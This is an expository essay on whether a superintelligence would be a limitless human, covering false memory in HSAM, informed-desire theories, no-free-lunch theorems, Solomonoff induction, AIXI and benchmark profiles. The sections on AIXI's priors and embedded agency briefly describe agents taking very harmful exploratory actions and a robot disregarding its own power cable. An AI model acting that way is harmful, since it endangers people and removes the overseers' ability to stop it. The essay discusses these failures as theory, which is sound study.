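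Patihis, Frenda and colleagues tested whether people with highly superior autobiographical memory (HSAM) are immune to false memories by comparing 20 of them with 38 others of similar age and sex (*False memories in highly superior autobiographical memory individuals*, 2013).

In one test, participants saw 20 lists of 15 words. The words in each list all related to a word that was missing from it, as "bed", "rest" and "dream" relate to "sleep". Both groups later claimed to have seen about 14 of the 20 missing words. The HSAM group correctly recognised 77 per cent of the words that had been in the lists, compared with 65 per cent for the other group.

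In another test, participants looked at photographs of two thefts and later read descriptions of them containing six false details among 94 true sentences. When asked about the photographs, the HSAM group gave an average of 2.65 answers that matched the false details, against 1.92 for the comparison group. The groups did equally badly on a stricter measure, which counted only false details that people also said they had seen in the photographs. Patihis and colleagues note that the HSAM group scored higher on questionnaires about becoming absorbed in experiences and having vivid fantasies, so people in that group may have pictured the false details more strongly as they read.

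The researchers also falsely told participants that there was film of United Airlines flight 93 crashing on 11 September 2001. On a questionnaire, 20 per cent of the HSAM group and 29 per cent of the others said they had seen it. In a later interview, after the interviewer carefully explained the film in question, 10 and 18 per cent still said so.

Twenty people are too few to show that the two groups are equally suggestible. On the word lists, the true difference could be about ten percentage points in either direction. But the question was whether exceptional memory prevents false memories, and Patihis told National Geographic that the small sample would have mattered more if one group had shown none.

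People with HSAM probably remember in the same way as everyone else, by rebuilding an event from fragments, but have more fragments to work with. If so, their minds are still human even though they have lost much of a human limit, as the subtraction view predicts. They also still form false memories. An engineer who wanted to remove these would have to replace the rebuilding process, and psychologists such as Daniel Schacter have argued that people use the same process to imagine the future. HSAM is only a partial test of the subtraction view, because people with HSAM still forget a great deal, as their average laboratory scores show, and nobody has observed a person who forgets nothing.

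### Why a chain of small steps proves little

Removing a person's limits slowly would not guarantee that the final mind is like the first, because small changes can add up to a large one. A painter can get from white to black through greys so close that nobody can tell neighbours apart. A defender of the subtraction view therefore could not dismiss the details of the changes by arguing that engineers would go slowly and each step would leave the mind almost as it was.

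Small changes can add up quickly. Suppose each step replaces 5 per cent of the mind's remaining human methods. After 14 steps it has fewer than half of the original methods, and after 45 it has fewer than a tenth.

A long series of steps does not prove that the two ends are different either, because the result also depends on how much each step changes. Chalmers considers the possibility that a 10 per cent gain in intelligence leads to a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. However many generations follow, the total gain never reaches 22 per cent.

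Gradual change might still preserve personal identity. A woman of seventy is the same person she was at five, although she thinks very differently. But the same person could come to have a different kind of mind, just as the same animal crawls as a caterpillar and flies as a butterfly.

A more careful version of the argument replaces parts without changing what they do. In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, Venkatesh Rao imagines a salamander whose neurons someone swaps, one at a time, for silicon circuits that do the same job. Rao finds no good reason to think the animal's experience must disappear along the way, or to rule out that it does. Its behaviour, at least, should stay roughly the same, because each swap is meant to preserve it. Removing a limit is different because it is meant to make some part of the mind do more than it did before.

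Removing the same limits in a different order may also produce a differently organised group of minds. Suppose the engineers let a mind copy itself before they enlarge its working memory. A thousand copies might divide up the sciences, spend centuries of their own time on separate specialities and keep in touch through meetings and summaries. By the time the engineers enlarged their working memories, the copies would be specialists with settled habits. If the engineers enlarged the working memory first, a single mind might learn to think about several sciences at once, and all its copies would work that way.

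The two groups might eventually arrive at the same design, if one program is best for their hardware and both can reach it. But a mind can get stuck at a local maximum, where every small change makes it worse even though a much better design exists further away. Chalmers mentions this as a reason why people might be unable to build minds better than their own, but finds it implausible that humans are at such a point. It is unknown whether a more advanced mind would get stuck.

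### Abilities that no human has

Even if the engineers removed every limit, the copy might still lack some abilities, as Bostrom argues in his discussion of quality superintelligence. Other animals lack complex language and have little capacity for long-term planning. Some people with congenital amusia cannot recognise or hum a simple tune, although their minds work normally in most other ways. Ordinary musical ability must therefore depend on some specialised circuitry as well as general intelligence. Bostrom infers that there may be other talents for which no human has the circuitry, and that a system with no more computing power than a brain might gain enormously from having them.

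The reading guide *Superintelligence 5* suggests listing such talents and working out what people could do with them. One might be the ability to see the structure of a million-line program as immediately as people see a face. A person with unlimited time could work out the same structure line by line, but that would be a different ability, just as measuring the distances between someone's features is different from recognising them.

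Bostrom's argument is about what is possible and gives no reason to expect a particular talent in a given machine. It does raise a problem for the subtraction view, because a missing talent is not a limit on time, memory or computation, and removing those limits would not supply it. Someone would have to add the talent without a pattern for it in the human mind.

Immanuel Kant argued in sections 76 and 77 of the *Critique of Judgment* (1790) that an intellect without human restrictions would differ in kind from a human one. Human understanding, which he calls discursive, works with general concepts, and these do not settle the details of the things they cover. Someone who has the concept of a tree still has to look at a particular tree to find out how many leaves it has. An intuitive understanding would grasp the whole directly and know the parts through it. It would also not need to distinguish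 the possible from the actual. People draw that distinction only because they can think of things that their senses do not give them.

Kant claimed only that the idea of such an intellect contains no contradiction, not that one exists. More speed or memory would not produce one, since a person who could count every leaf in a microsecond would still have to count. Like people, every machine that anyone knows how to build gets its information from outside, through sensors or data, so Kant's distinction groups it with human minds. His argument makes a difference in kind conceivable, but it also suggests that people and any superintelligence they build will share this basic dependence on outside information.

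Rao doubts that descriptions of superhuman minds mean anything definite. He thinks people take a poorly understood trait, such as intelligence, and pick one measurable part of it, such as how many moves ahead a player can think. Then, he says, they imagine that number rising until it amounts to superintelligence. He points out that by that measure, a printed bus schedule arguably thinks 1,000 moves ahead.

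The example is a good reason not to rely on one measurement. It is a weaker objection to definitions based on performance in virtually all domains, because a bus schedule fails nearly every test. Chalmers also shows how to avoid a general notion of intelligence by choosing a specific ability, such as programming, that helps a system build successors with more of that ability, and then asking which other abilities increase with it. A claim about superhuman programming is definite enough to be true or false.

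That second question raises a difficulty for the subtraction view. Someone who imagines a "super" person assumes that memory, calculation, judgement and tact all increase together, partly because abilities tend to be correlated in people. Chalmers notes that those correlations might not hold in other kinds of system. Rao's doubt therefore counts more against the prediction of "a person, but more so" than against the idea of superintelligence.

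### The fully informed self

Moral philosophers have argued about an idealised person for a different reason. People often want things that are bad for them because they lack information. In a post on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to drink a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. What is good for a person might instead be what they would want if they knew all the facts.

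This cannot be quite right, because a person who knew everything would have different needs. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but their fully informed self already knows and has no wish to. In 1986 Peter Railton avoided this problem by proposing that what is good for a person, A, is what an improved version, A+, would want A to want. A+ has full information and, in a passage quoted in Metapsychology's *Facts, Values, and Norms*, "unqualified cognitive and imaginative powers".

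Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) applies a similar idea to the goals of a superintelligence. It proposes that the superintelligence act on what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together, to the extent that people's wishes would then agree. Yudkowsky counts thinking better, for example with more neurons, as part of thinking faster. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes the idea as what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew and could think as fast as it does.

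The LessWrong post distinguishes between idealised and extrapolated agents, a distinction that also applies to the flawless human. An *idealised* agent has certain perfect features, however it got them. An *extrapolated* agent is what a particular person would become through a particular series of changes, whether or not the result is perfect. The copied brain is an extrapolated agent, so it would not necessarily become an ideal one.

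David Sobel argued in 1994 that the fully informed person, A+, cannot do the job these theories require. People's outlooks change over time, so each person has many informed selves, who may give conflicting advice. Some lives can also be judged only by living them, and living one may make it impossible to appreciate another. To judge each life separately, A+ might have to live as a monk, forget it, live as a gambler, forget that, and get all the memories back at the end. But remembering a monk's life with a gambler's memories is not like being a monk, and the process might drive A+ mad. A+ might also decide that A would be better off dead because A's abilities are so poor.

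Sobel's example is also relevant to the brain copy, because A+ has to forget in order to judge fairly. Forgetting is a human limit, and removing it would make A+ a worse judge of some lives.

Connie Rosati added two objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) describes in a review. The first is that A+ needs empathy to understand how tactless remarks hurt. If A has none, A may not care what this empathetic adviser wants, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order what a chocolate-loving version of themselves would choose. Rosati also doubts that A+ is possible, because anyone who could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of deliberate insensitivity would have to be so changeable that they had no character of their own on which to base a preference.

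Parts of this argument have good replies. Norlin says that Rosati shows only that A+ is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible, and that her objections do not apply if "full information" means only what the person is capable of knowing. Beaulieu (1997) argues that A's wishes already include ideals about what sort of person to be, so advice from a better self can still matter to A. The writer gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, objects that Sobel's argument requires a judge who never makes a mistake. By a theorem in computer science, no program can answer every question of certain kinds about what other programs will do, so that requirement would also rule out any moral system that has to judge such cases. An adviser who is usually right may be good enough.

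The LessWrong post proposes a parliament as an answer to Sobel's problem of conflicting advice. An AI would simulate many versions of a person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and let them vote and trade. No single mind would then need to have lived every life. But using many versions means accepting that "this person without limits" does not pick out a single mind, the same difficulty that the order of changes raised for the copied brain.

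David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone should idealise, in a passage quoted in gwern's discussion. People charge a watch's battery because the watch might otherwise show the wrong time. If whatever it showed were automatically right, there would be no reason to charge it. Likewise, if A+'s wishes *make* things good for A, it is unclear what errors the improvements are supposed to correct. An engineer can remove arithmetic mistakes from the brain copy because arithmetic has an independent standard, but it is much less clear that values have one.

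For the same reason, the copy might not keep its human values. Chalmers contrasts David Hume's view that a perfectly rational mind could have any values with Kant's view that some values are more rational than others. If Kant was right, a sufficiently rational successor might reject the values it started with. Chalmers leans towards Hume's view but is not sure.

Yudkowsky used *distance* for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person it came from. He thought that at a great enough distance, the result might be too alien for that person to comprehend. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, finds a related restriction in Railton's theory, because what a person's informed self can reasonably want for them depends on what it could reliably tell them.

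Yudkowsky proposed giving these distant selves more power to forbid than to command. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that they would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could understand. An AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

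## Why even an unlimited reasoner has blind spots

Learning from experience could be like arithmetic, which has the same answers for every mind, or like values, which may differ from mind to mind. If there is one perfect way to draw conclusions from evidence, minds that lose their limits should all come to reason that way, and the subtraction view has the single standard it needs. Mathematicians and philosophers have proved a good deal about whether such a method exists, and some of their results hold even for learners with unlimited time and memory.

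### No learner is best on every problem

Suppose a forager has tested five red mushrooms, all poisonous, and has to judge three more. Each of the three is either poisonous (P) or edible (E), so there are eight possibilities. One learner expects more of the same and guesses PPP, another expects the opposite and guesses EEE, and a third guesses PEP for no particular reason. The table shows how many mushrooms each would get right.

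| True labels | Guess PPP | Guess EEE | Guess PEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPP | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| PPE | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| PEP | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| PEE | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| EPP | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| EPE | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| EEP | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| EEE | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Any other guess would also average 1.5, because each mushroom is poisonous in four of the rows and edible in the other four. The five earlier tests don't help, since all eight rows are consistent with them. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives the general count. If a learner has seen m of n cases, each with k possible labels, then k^(n − m) complete labellings fit the data. Any guess about an unseen case is right in exactly 1/k of those labellings.

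This is a simple *no-free-lunch theorem*. David Wolpert published the first theorems of this kind in 1996, for learning, and he and William Macready added one for search in 1997. A search program might look for the lowest point in a landscape by measuring the height at one place after another. Averaged over all possible landscapes, a program that heads downhill does no better than one that heads uphill.

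Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, applies the result to scientific method. Researchers often choose between methods by *cross-validation*, which means keeping the method that best predicts data they have set aside. Someone could instead keep the method that predicts those data worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the two policies perform equally well. Researchers still prefer cross-validation, and Wolpert points out that this preference rests on an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to write down.

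Wolpert does not believe that all possible worlds are equally likely, and uses the equal average only as a tool. His more basic result is that a learner's expected performance equals

Σ P(f) × S(f),

where the sum runs over all possible worlds f, P(f) is the probability of world f, and S(f) is how well the learner does in it. P depends only on the world and S only on the learner. Suppose the row PPP has a probability of one half and the other seven rows share the rest equally. The learner who expects more of the same then averages 2.14 correct answers, the one who guesses PEP averages 1.71, and the contrarian averages 0.86. A learner with unlimited computation could work out the best guess for any given P, but no amount of computation would tell it which P is true.

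There may still be a single best way to reason from given assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, argue that many standard learning algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model that expresses the user's assumptions. It is reasonable to ask such an algorithm to do as well as possible relative to the model, and some demonstrably do. But the subtraction view also needs a best set of assumptions, and *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes from the no-free-lunch theorems that any claim to learn "in general" presupposes some range of tasks.

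### A preference for simplicity

The most promising candidate for a best assumption is that the world is fairly simple. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) develops this reply using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints a given piece of data. A short program can print a million alternating 0s and 1s, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly needs a program about as long as the record.

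Patterned data are extremely rare among all possible data. At most one string in 512 has a program 10 bits shorter than itself, and at most one in about 524,000 has a program 20 bits shorter. The no-free-lunch theorem therefore averages almost entirely over noise, from which nobody could learn anything. Goldblum and colleagues showed that real data sets, by contrast, compress well.

Goldblum and colleagues also found that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns, even in data unlike anything the networks were designed for. In one experiment, they rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into the shape of images, gave them to networks built for recognising pictures, and could still prove that the networks would do well on unseen cases. In another, the language model GPT-3 gave much higher probabilities to number sequences that came from short formulas, and untrained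 language models with random settings had the same bias. The researchers conclude that one flexible learner with a bias towards simple answers can do well on a very wide range of real problems.

Igel and Toussaint reach a similar conclusion about search in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. For a set of equally likely problems, all search methods perform equally well on average only if shuffling the values of any problem in the set always produces a problem that is also in the set. Igel and Toussaint argue that the problems people actually face are unlikely to meet this condition. For example, randomly shuffling the heights on a map of Switzerland would not produce a map of another country.

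Wolpert answers that a preference for short programs is itself an assumption about P, so its success is consistent with the theorems. This is correct, but it concedes that a learner that assumes the world is simple will do well if the world is simple, whether or not anyone can justify the assumption without circular reasoning. The evidence that the world is simple is considerable but somewhat one-sided, because people mostly collect data where they expect to find a pattern.

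Two learners can both prefer the simplest explanation and still disagree about which one it is, because simplicity is measured by the length of a program, and that length depends on the programming language.

### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described what a perfect preference for simplicity might look like. A learner sees a sequence of 0s and 1s and has to predict the next symbol. *Solomonoff induction* considers every program that could have printed the sequence so far and gives the shorter ones more weight:

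M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)).

Here x is the sequence so far, and ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits. The sum runs over all programs whose output begins with x on some fixed universal computer (one that can run any program), except those that only add unused bits to a shorter program. The probability that the next symbol is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

The weight 2^(−ℓ(p)) is the chance of producing p by tossing a coin for each bit, so M(x) is the chance that a program written at random prints x. Short programs dominate the sum. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Marcus Hutter gives the approximation M(x) ≈ 2^(−K(x)), where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x.

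Suppose the sequence so far is 010101 and only two programs could have printed it. One is 10 bits long and prints 01 forever, and the other is 13 bits long and prints 010101 and then only 1s. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so the next symbol is 0 with probability 8/9. If a 1 appears instead, the shorter program is ruled out and all further predictions come from the longer one.

*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains why this way of combining predictors is so powerful. Suppose a predictor loses −log₂ q bits whenever it gave probability q to the symbol that appeared, so a fifty-fifty guess loses one bit. A weighted mixture of predictors then never loses more than −log₂ w bits beyond the loss of any member whose starting weight was w. If that weight was 2^(−100), the mixture loses at most 100 bits more than the member over a sequence of any length, the same as the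 loss from 100 fifty-fifty guesses. Because Solomonoff's mixture covers every pattern that a computer could produce, it eventually learns any of them.

This gives the subtraction view its best mathematical support. Two minds using Solomonoff induction with different programming languages might disagree at first, but if a computable process generated their data, their predictions would almost certainly converge. Their starting assumptions would matter less as the evidence grew, like the belief about the true average in the earlier example of the learner who shrinks estimates.

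### AIXI and its prior

A mind also has to act. In 2000 Hutter combined Solomonoff induction with decision-making in a model called *AIXI*, which has become the standard picture of an agent with unlimited computation. The agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. AIXI is the policy π, or rule for choosing an action after any history, with the highest value of

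W(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν).

The sum runs over all computable environments ν, and K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν. V(π, ν) is the policy's expected total reward in ν, with later rewards counting for less and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weights 2^(−K(ν)) are AIXI's *prior*, its degrees of belief before it has seen anything. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter argues that AIXI could learn any learnable task, and calls it a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem.

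Even so, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) stresses that AIXI gets the highest reward only on average under its prior, not in every environment. In one possible world, pressing the left button first gives full reward for ever and pressing the right one first gives nothing for ever. In another, the buttons are reversed. The agent has to press one before it has learned anything, so any policy that does well in one world does badly in the other.

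The prior can do much more damage than this. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct a "dogmatic prior". Suppose AIXI has a routine, such as staying in one room, that will earn it 0.2 out of a possible 1. Its prior gives a probability of 10/11 to the hypothesis that the world is normal while AIXI keeps to the routine but gives zero reward forever after any departure. The remaining 1/11 goes to the usual mixture of environments. Leaving the room is then worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09, even if every environment in that mixture gives the full reward outside, so AIXI stays for the 0.2.

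No later evidence corrects this belief while AIXI stays in the room, because both hypotheses predict the same observations there and so keep the same probabilities. AIXI has unlimited computation and applies Bayes' rule without mistakes, but it will never find out what is outside unless its prospects in the room fall below 0.1.

Leike and Hutter also apply the construction to prediction, with one point for each correct symbol. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior may keep to a routine that gets only every third symbol right, even though tossing a coin would get half of them right.

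Shane Legg and Hutter proposed W(π) as a measure of intelligence in 2007. AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible by that measure, but only if the measure uses the same prior as the agent. If the measure uses a suitably different prior, AIXI scores close to the minimum, and a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum. The ranking of the invented machines A and B reversed in the same way when the tasks had different weights.

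One remedy is to exclude such strange priors. Leike and Hutter agree that theirs are unnatural, but report that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Another remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. The agent in the room would then eventually go out. But in some worlds, going out even once does permanent harm, and Leike and Hutter note that one agent designed to explore enough has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. How much an agent should explore depends on the world, which it can learn about only by exploring.

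Removing every limit on computation therefore does not make agents think alike. Two AIXIs with different priors could start in the same environment and behave differently forever without either making an error in reasoning.

### What no computer can calculate

Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can calculate M(x) exactly. The calculation requires finding every program whose output begins with x. Some programs run for a very long time before they print the next symbol, and others run forever without printing it. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always tell whether another program will finish, and for the same reason no program can always tell whether another will print its next symbol. A faster computer could check more programs, but would always leave some undecided.

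Sterkenburg gives several reasons to doubt that real minds approach the ideal of Solomonoff induction as they get more computing power. A computer can produce a series of approximations that eventually settles on the right prediction, but at no point can anyone be sure that the next approximation will be better than the last. No method that a computer can run learns every computable pattern, which is the property that made the ideal attractive. Any working predictor, however poor, also counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction under some choice of universal computer and time limit, and two approximations may never come to agree with each other. Saying that a more powerful mind would approach the ideal therefore hardly restricts what that mind would be like.

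### An agent inside its world

AIXI is also outside the world it reasons about. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic. AIXI exchanges actions and observations with its environment like a person playing a video game, and nothing in the game can alter the player. Any real agent is *embedded*, meaning that it is smaller than its environment and made of the same kind of parts.

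An AIXI-like robot might therefore treat its own power cable as just another object. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the original AIXI as assuming that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. The robot could predict what it would see after cutting the cable, but it could not represent that it would no longer be choosing anything. A human child can learn without dying that death would end its ability to choose, partly because the child knows its body is like other people's.

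AIXI also cannot fully describe a world that contains AIXI, because its hypotheses include only environments that a program can generate, at least approximately, and AIXI itself is not computable. Researchers have tried to repair the model. The 2025 paper analyses a variant that explains its own actions by the same rules as its observations, and proves both encouraging and discouraging results about it. Demski and Garrabrant divide the wider problem into four questions: how an embedded agent should make decisions, how it can model a world larger than itself, how it can trust the successors it builds, and how it can keep its own parts from working against it.

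These are defects of the model, not predictions about superintelligence. People are also embedded in the world they reason about, and they can still reason about it. But the usual mathematical model of an unlimited mind leaves out this embeddedness, which every real mind has to deal with, and more computing power would not fix the omission.

### A sequence that defeats its predictor

Suppose a program always gives an answer when someone asks it to predict the next symbol in a sequence. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument in 1963 that any such program has a blind spot. Let p(x) be the program's prediction after the sequence x. Now build a sequence by starting with the opposite of the program's first prediction and always continuing with the opposite of its next one:

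next symbol = 1 − p(symbols so far).

A computer can generate this sequence by running the predictor and reversing each answer, so the predictor gets every symbol wrong. This is called a *diagonal argument*, after a method Georg Cantor used to prove that some infinite sets are larger than others.

For example, take a predictor that chooses whichever symbol has been more common so far and chooses 0 if there is a tie.

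| Symbols so far | Prediction | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 | 0 | 1 |

The predictor gets every symbol of the sequence 10101… wrong, even though any child could continue it. A second predictor that runs the first and reverses its answer gets every symbol of that sequence right. But the second predictor fails on every symbol of 00000…, which the original predicts without error.

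*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) describes a way to combine two prediction methods. The combined predictor follows one method until it makes a mistake, then switches to the other until that makes a mistake, and so on. It eventually learns everything that either method can learn. With the two methods above, it makes one error on 10101… and none on 00000…, but it gets every symbol wrong in 1101010…, the alternating sequence with an extra 1 in front. A programmer could add this sequence as a special case, but the new program would have a blind spot somewhere else. Putnam concluded, in a passage that Belot quotes, that "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine".

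Each predictor has infinitely many of these sequences, because the reversal can begin after any opening. Random guessing does not help, because if the predictor gives probabilities, the sequence can always continue with whichever symbol was given the lower one. On average, the predictor then does no better than a coin flip. Solomonoff induction avoids this problem only because no computer can run it, so no computer can carry out the reversal.

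A single predictor can still match a very wide range of others. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (Leshem, 2026) constructs one that does about as well, in the long run, as every predictor in a class called primitive recursive. Roughly, a program is in this class if the number of times each loop will repeat is set before the loop starts. The class includes almost any program people would want to run. But the new predictor cannot itself belong to the class, and no computable predictor can match all the computable ones. Leshem also constructs a computable sequence on which every predictor in the class does no better than chance, while the average loss of a suitably arranged version of the new predictor shrinks to zero.

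### The price of a powerful predictor

Legg (2006) showed in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no simple program can learn all fairly simple sequences. A program can generate any predictor's worst sequence by running the predictor and reversing its answers. This takes only a short instruction on top of the predictor itself, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A 1,000-bit predictor therefore fails on some sequence with a complexity of about 1,000 bits. To learn every sequence up to a complexity of n, a predictor must have a complexity of roughly n itself.

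Solomonoff's formula fits on one line, but Legg's theorem shows that no computable predictor can be both that simple and that powerful. The theorem assumes unlimited time, memory and data, so more of these would not remove the restriction. A powerful predictor also needs information that it could not get by watching the sequence, which someone or something must supply.

Legg proved that every formal system of mathematics has a complexity limit. If a particular predictor learns all sequences up to some level of complexity above that limit, nobody can prove within the system that it does. He estimated the limit at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of system, which is less than the length of this paragraph in an ordinary text file. Engineers might build an extremely general predictor by experiment, but they could not prove how general it was.

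### Whether the hard sequences are contrived

One reasonable objection is that nobody will ever meet these sequences, because they are constructed only to defeat a particular program. Legg's results support this objection surprisingly well. He describes a single short predictor that learns every sequence whose nth symbol, for all large enough n, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. After seeing n symbols, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and follows the first one that matches. After 30 symbols this takes up to about 4.6 billion billion steps, so the predictor is useless in practice. But a mind that could run it would learn practically any sequence that a physical process could produce. The sequences it failed to learn would take so long to compute that nothing in its world would ever generate many of their symbols.

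Belot gives a reason to think that failure is normal. Suppose two players build an infinite sequence by taking turns to add as many symbols as they like. The first wants a given predictor's errors to become vanishingly rare, and the second wants to prevent this. Belot proves that the second player can beat any predictor by adding enough wrongly predicted symbols on each turn that at least half of all the symbols so far are errors. If the predictor is computable, so is this strategy. In this sense, the sequences a program can learn are far rarer than those it cannot, even among sequences that a computer could generate.

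But this does not answer the objection. Belot's result concerns how the learnable sequences are spread among all the others. Like the equal average over mushrooms, it gives no information about which sequences the world produces, and those sequences, such as tides and sentences, do not come from a player trying to make predictors fail.

Some sequences do come from such a player. Anyone with a copy of a predictor and enough computing power to run it can generate its worst sequence, and software is easy to copy. A spammer with a copy of a spam filter can keep changing a message until it gets through. The filter sorts messages instead of predicting symbols, but the attack is similar. A predictor can be protected by making its choices random, which holds an opponent to an even chance, but it then loses any advantage it had from being clever.

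Two superintelligences can face the same problem even if neither has a stolen copy of the other. Suppose they play a game in which each shows a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If each predicted the other perfectly, both would win, which is impossible. So at least one of them must be capable of error, however powerful they are. Legg's enormous predictor avoided this problem because everything in its world was much weaker than it was. But an embedded mind might share its world with rivals, successors and copies of itself, and some of what it most needed to predict would be about as powerful as it was.

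The theorems prove that every computable mind has blind spots, but not that a given mind will often run into its own. How often it does depends on what it has to predict and on who is trying to mislead it. Researchers can look for blind spots directly in trained systems, and the ones they have found come more from training than from the limits shown by diagonal arguments.

The argument also applies to people. If a computer could simulate a brain, as Chalmers argues, it could also generate a sequence that the brain would keep predicting wrongly, even if the brain belonged to a flawless human. The theorems therefore give no reason to expect a superintelligence's blind spots to be stranger than a person's. They do give a reason to care about how a mind works as well as how often it is right, because two minds of different design can catch some of each other's mistakes. For example, the alternating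 sequence that defeats one predictor is easy for a predictor that always makes the opposite guess.

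## How the abilities of AI systems differ from ours and from each other's

The theorems about prediction apply to every computable mind, so researchers have to test a particular machine to find out where it is strong or weak. They have now given many AI models a large number of *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and people have taken some of the same tests. AI profiles should come to resemble Machine A's, which had the same shape as a human's but was higher throughout, if superintelligence will be a human thinker with everything scaled up, and should look more like Machine B's if it will be a different kind of mind.

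### Ranking every mind on one scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject what they call the linear model, the common description of AI progress as movement along a single scale, from narrow AI that does one thing well, through human-level intelligence, to superintelligence. They point out that even forecasts of exponential growth in intelligence rely on this model, since a graph of that growth needs a quantity on its vertical axis.

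The main criticism is of the point on the scale marked "human level". That point moves, as it did when people stopped treating chess as a pinnacle of intellect once machines had mastered it. The point is also vague, since any way of weighting a system's strengths and weaknesses is arbitrary. It is hard to justify making one species the standard. Apes presumably have general intelligence although they cannot spell, and people would do badly if they were judged by a dolphin's abilities at sea.

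Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer to compare minds by how familiar or strange they are to us. A dog is more familiar than an octopus, but even an octopus has a body and needs to find food and a mate. AI systems did not evolve and have no such needs, which is part of why the philosophers consider them the strangest intelligence people have met.

The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term *savant systems* for AI that is far above people in some respects and below them in others. If AI keeps developing in this way, there may never be a system that performs like an ordinary person in every respect. Anyone waiting for such a system as a sign that superintelligence is near could miss superintelligence when it arrives.

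A defender of the single scale can accept all of that and still argue that different systems pass the same levels of intelligence, just as climbers on different paths up a mountain all pass the three-quarter mark. Chilson and Schwitzgebel answer that intelligence has no well-defined summit, and so no three-quarter mark.

Test results can settle part of this dispute. Suppose each mind has a single level of ability, and a higher level means a higher expected score on every test. Then, apart from luck, a mind that does better than another on one test should do at least as well on all the others. If one mind consistently does better on one test and the other consistently does better on a second, the assumption is false.

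People and AI models cannot be ranked on a single scale of ability, because the models do better on some tests and worse on others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each, the best AI models get about 95 per cent right. Highly skilled people who have or are working towards doctorates in other subjects get 22 per cent, slightly less than they would by guessing. But when the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, in March 2026, people could solve every game and leading AI models scored under 1 per cent.

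This rules out an exact ranking of all minds on all tasks. A rough ranking might still be useful if reversals were rare, and they are fairly rare among AI models.

### A general factor among AI models

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank AI models. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With five models, the correlation would be 0.7 if the best model on one benchmark came third on the other, the second and third each moved up a place, and the last two stayed where they were.

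Models that do well in one subject also tend to do well in others. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in coding nearly as well as another coding test would. Epoch AI uses this result to justify the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model.

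Part of the agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones, since a model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 at almost anything. For example, nine models could come from three generations of three, with every newer generation beating every older one on both of two tests. Even if the two tests ranked the models within each generation in exactly opposite orders, the rank correlation over all nine would be 0.8, higher than the median that Epoch AI found. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates inflates its correlations. They are good evidence that newer models are better at nearly everything, but weaker evidence that models of the same age have the same strengths.

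A different method gives a similar result. *Principal component analysis* finds the weighted sums of test scores that account for as much of the variation between models as possible. Greg Burnham's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Epoch AI, late 2025) applied it to the data behind the index. The first component accounted for about half of the variance. Its weights were all positive and of similar size, so a model that scored high on it tended to do well at mathematics, coding and general reasoning. Burnham had to fill gaps in the data with estimates from the five most similar models, which may have made the scores look more consistent than they are.

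A general factor among AI models also can't show that one scale fits both models and people. The following scores are invented.

| Test-taker | Science questions | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60 | 20 |
| Model 2 | 75 | 35 |
| Model 3 | 90 | 50 |
| Person 1 | 20 | 70 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 80 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 90 |

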